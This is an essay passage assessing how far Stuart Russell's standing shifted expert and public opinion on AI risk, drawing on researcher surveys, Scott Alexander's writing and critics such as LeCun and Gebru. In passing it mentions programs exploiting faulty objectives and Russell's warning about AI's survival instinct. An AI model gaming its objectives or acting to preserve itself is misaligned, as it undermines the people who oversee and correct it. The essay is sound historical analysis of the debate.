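Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, though their own evidence was thin. Only 31 per cent of the people Müller and Bostrom approached had replied, and those from a conference on human-level AI were about twice as likely to reply. Dafoe had already helped to collect better data as one of the organizers of the 2016 survey. The Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's institute at Oxford supported that survey, so those measuring concern about AI often shared that concern.

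Anyone who had read Etzioni's question could have made most of the case against him. But Etzioni's subtitle referred to "the people who should really know", and Russell was one of them. Unlike Bostrom, a philosopher, Russell could say that his own answer was among those Etzioni had counted as reassurance.

### Who counted as a real expert

The argument about credentials had already started by May 2015, when Ramez Naam noted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had all warned about AI but that none of them was an AI researcher. Naam turned to AI researchers, including Etzioni, who said that the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy.

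Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had seen this kind of objection change over the years. When he became interested in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone but "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. After Hawking, Gates and Musk spoke up, people told him that real experts in the field still didn't believe in it. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he replied to Naam with a list of prominent researchers who took the risk seriously. He put Russell first, described his prizes and fellowships at length, and said he was trying to serve as an ambassador to other academics.

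Alexander's list counters the claim that no real expert was worried. It doesn't show how many were, because he included only people who had made strong statements. It also makes Russell look less like a pioneer, since others on it had evidently taken up the subject without relying on his standing. Hans Moravec had written about machines surpassing people in the 1990s, and Shane Legg had discussed the dangers in his doctoral thesis before helping to found DeepMind. David McAllester had led the discussion of long-term control at the AAAI meeting in 2009.

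Other researchers may have been waiting for permission to speak openly. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, "at the risk of going out on a limb". He clearly felt that his colleagues might think less of him. Russell said on the radio in 2014 that senior researchers had private worries, which is what we would expect if people were waiting for permission, but they were unnamed, so nobody can check whether they later spoke out. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, did say publicly that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. But he had already predicted an intelligence explosion within a few decades, so Russell can't have introduced him to the idea.

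People outside the profession treated Russell's agreement as evidence. On LessWrong, one reader of his 2014 essay found it striking that an entirely respectable, mainstream researcher was now saying something close to MIRI's view. The reader decided to trust MIRI more as a result and asked whether it had influenced Russell. Another pointed out that Russell's textbook had cited Yudkowsky in 2009. His agreement would have supported MIRI more strongly if he had reached the same conclusion independently. He had read at least some of the outsiders, so it mainly showed that a very competent judge found some of their arguments sound.

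Open Philanthropy funded CHAI partly because of Russell's seniority and good reputation in the field. This is the clearest record of his standing giving him access to funding. His standing therefore helped produce research that others could judge on its own merits.

### The book as an artifact

Alexander returned to the subject in his 2020 review of *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex. He called the book important "as an artifact", meaning that its existence proved something regardless of its contents. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had previously been the book to point to, but it came out in 2014 and Bostrom was a philosopher. Russell's book was newer, and he was an expert in the relevant field.

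Alexander also thought that Russell had made the subject sound normal. Bostrom explored outrageous scenarios, such as a machine that freezes everyone so that it doesn't count as killing them. Russell started with social media, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, explained how each can do what people ask rather than what they want, and then extended the point to more powerful machines. Alexander could imagine his mother reading the book and nodding along. But he had some reservations about this method. If he is right that Russell and the press exaggerated some of the present dangers, including faked videos and political radicalization by algorithms, the book gained some of its respectability from weak examples.

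In his review of *Human Compatible*, Scott Alexander said the book proved that "top scientists" now thought AI safety worth writing books about, but it showed this only for Russell. Alexander was also close to the subject. He had been interested in AI risk for over a decade, and Russell quotes his blog at the end of the chapter on the debate. His review is better evidence of how the book helped people who already agreed with it, because they could now give a skeptical friend a book by someone who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

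Russell used his authority aggressively in that chapter. He wrote that he had "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, and he collected remarks by well-known AI researchers under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". He was especially hard on *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by a Stanford-based panel that included Etzioni and Brooks. The report said that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell took this to mean that serious researchers now considered human-level AI impossible. He found no argument for that position in the report and suspected tribalism.

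Russell's complaint about the missing argument is fair. But a "race of superhuman robots" is a much more specific idea than human-level AI, and the panel said only "probably". Tribalism may explain why some people reject a claim, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A researcher who already disagreed with him would probably have found this part of the book more irritating than persuasive.

### Researchers he did not persuade

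Etzioni, Ng, Brooks and LeCun all knew who Russell was but still disagreed with him. LeCun argued with him directly in 2019 and didn't change his mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still gives LeCun as the example of a prominent researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at effectively zero, compared with 99 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. Russell's failure to persuade them is roughly what we should expect if standing works mainly as evidence. A professor's opinion is most useful to people who can't assess the question themselves, and these researchers thought they could. Most of them were also prominent themselves. LeCun had helped to develop deep learning, whereas Russell had made his name in other parts of AI.

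Less famous researchers were also divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language. In that survey, 64 per cent disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That claim is stronger than the one in Russell's excerpt, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that many researchers would accept his description of the problem and reject his view of the stakes.

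Other critics objected to the attention such warnings received. In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, Russell's fame made things worse because it drew officials' time away from those harms and toward superintelligence.

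Many AI researchers shared these priorities to some extent. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how much concern each of eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86 per cent calling for substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals came seventh, just below bias, when Grace and colleagues ranked the dangers by extreme concern. Respondents could worry about all eleven, and more than 30 per cent thought each deserved at least substantial concern. The survey doesn't show that attention to one danger reduced attention to another. Russell devoted a chapter of *Human Compatible* to surveillance, bias, unemployment and autonomous weapons. Gebru and Bender's criticism is strongest where time or money is limited, as in a legislature or a research budget.

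### Other explanations for the change

Skeptics often attributed the alarm mainly to people other than Russell. Naam wrote about Musk, Hawking and Gates, and Etzioni wrote about Bostrom. *Superintelligence* and the warnings by Hawking and Musk all date from 2014, so by the first survey in 2016 researchers had been hearing about the risk for two years from people more famous than Russell. Hawking wrote his best-known article on the subject with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, which makes it even harder to separate his influence from Russell's. Some of the 70 per cent probably became interested through Bostrom or the newspapers, and then recognized the problem when they read Russell's version.

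Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had more authority than Russell among researchers who build neural networks. Both began to warn publicly about extinction in 2023 and said that recent language models had changed their minds. By then, the share of surveyed researchers who called Russell's problem very important, or one of the most important in the field, had already risen from 39 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Hinton and Bengio's warnings therefore can't explain that rise. The share was 54 per cent in October 2023, after they had spoken. Their warnings may have made it easier for people to speak in public, but a confidential survey wouldn't detect that.

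Progress in AI is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't match the surveys very neatly. If researchers had become worried because they thought powerful AI was closer, their forecasts should have moved at the same time. Instead:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task | Russell's problem is very important or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 39% |
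| 2022 | 2060 | 58% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 54% |

Concern rose by 19 points while the forecast moved by a year, then fell slightly when the forecast moved by 13 years. Progress may still have raised concern by giving researchers more examples of programs exploiting faulty objectives, as programs became more capable and more common. This may have persuaded them that the problem was real without making them expect superintelligence any sooner.

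Many of the respondents were also new. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so at least half had entered it after the first survey. If newcomers were more worried than earlier researchers, agreement could have risen a good deal without anyone changing their mind. There is some sign that newcomers were more worried. In 2023, 58 per cent of all respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 48 per cent of those who had been in their field for 20 years or more.

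Russell could reach newcomers most easily, because many had learned AI from his textbook and some had encountered the subject through CHAI. But they had also grown up with deep learning, read Bostrom or Yudkowsky online, and seen DeepMind and OpenAI set up safety teams. The surveys had no question about where respondents first heard the argument. Russell probably contributed to the change, mostly through teaching, funding and the wide circulation of his version of the problem, but nobody has measured how much.

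### His public role since 2019

Since *Human Compatible*, Russell has increasingly used his standing to reach people outside AI. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series by a leading public thinker, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. The four lectures covered long-term risk, weapons, jobs and his proposed alternative. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Amodei. He called for a regulator, a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, and the removal from the market of systems that break the rules.

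Russell also became the first president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its opening conference in Paris in February 2025, days before a government summit there. The name reflects an attempt to bring together people worried about losing control of future machines and those worried about present harms.

In 2026 Russell argued for compulsory certification in *The Guardian* and warned in New Delhi about AI's survival instinct. Most legislators and newspaper readers can't check his theorems or judge how well the assumptions fit real machines, so they must rely on his reputation much more than the researchers in Beijing did in 2013. They also hear from equally eminent researchers who think he is wrong.
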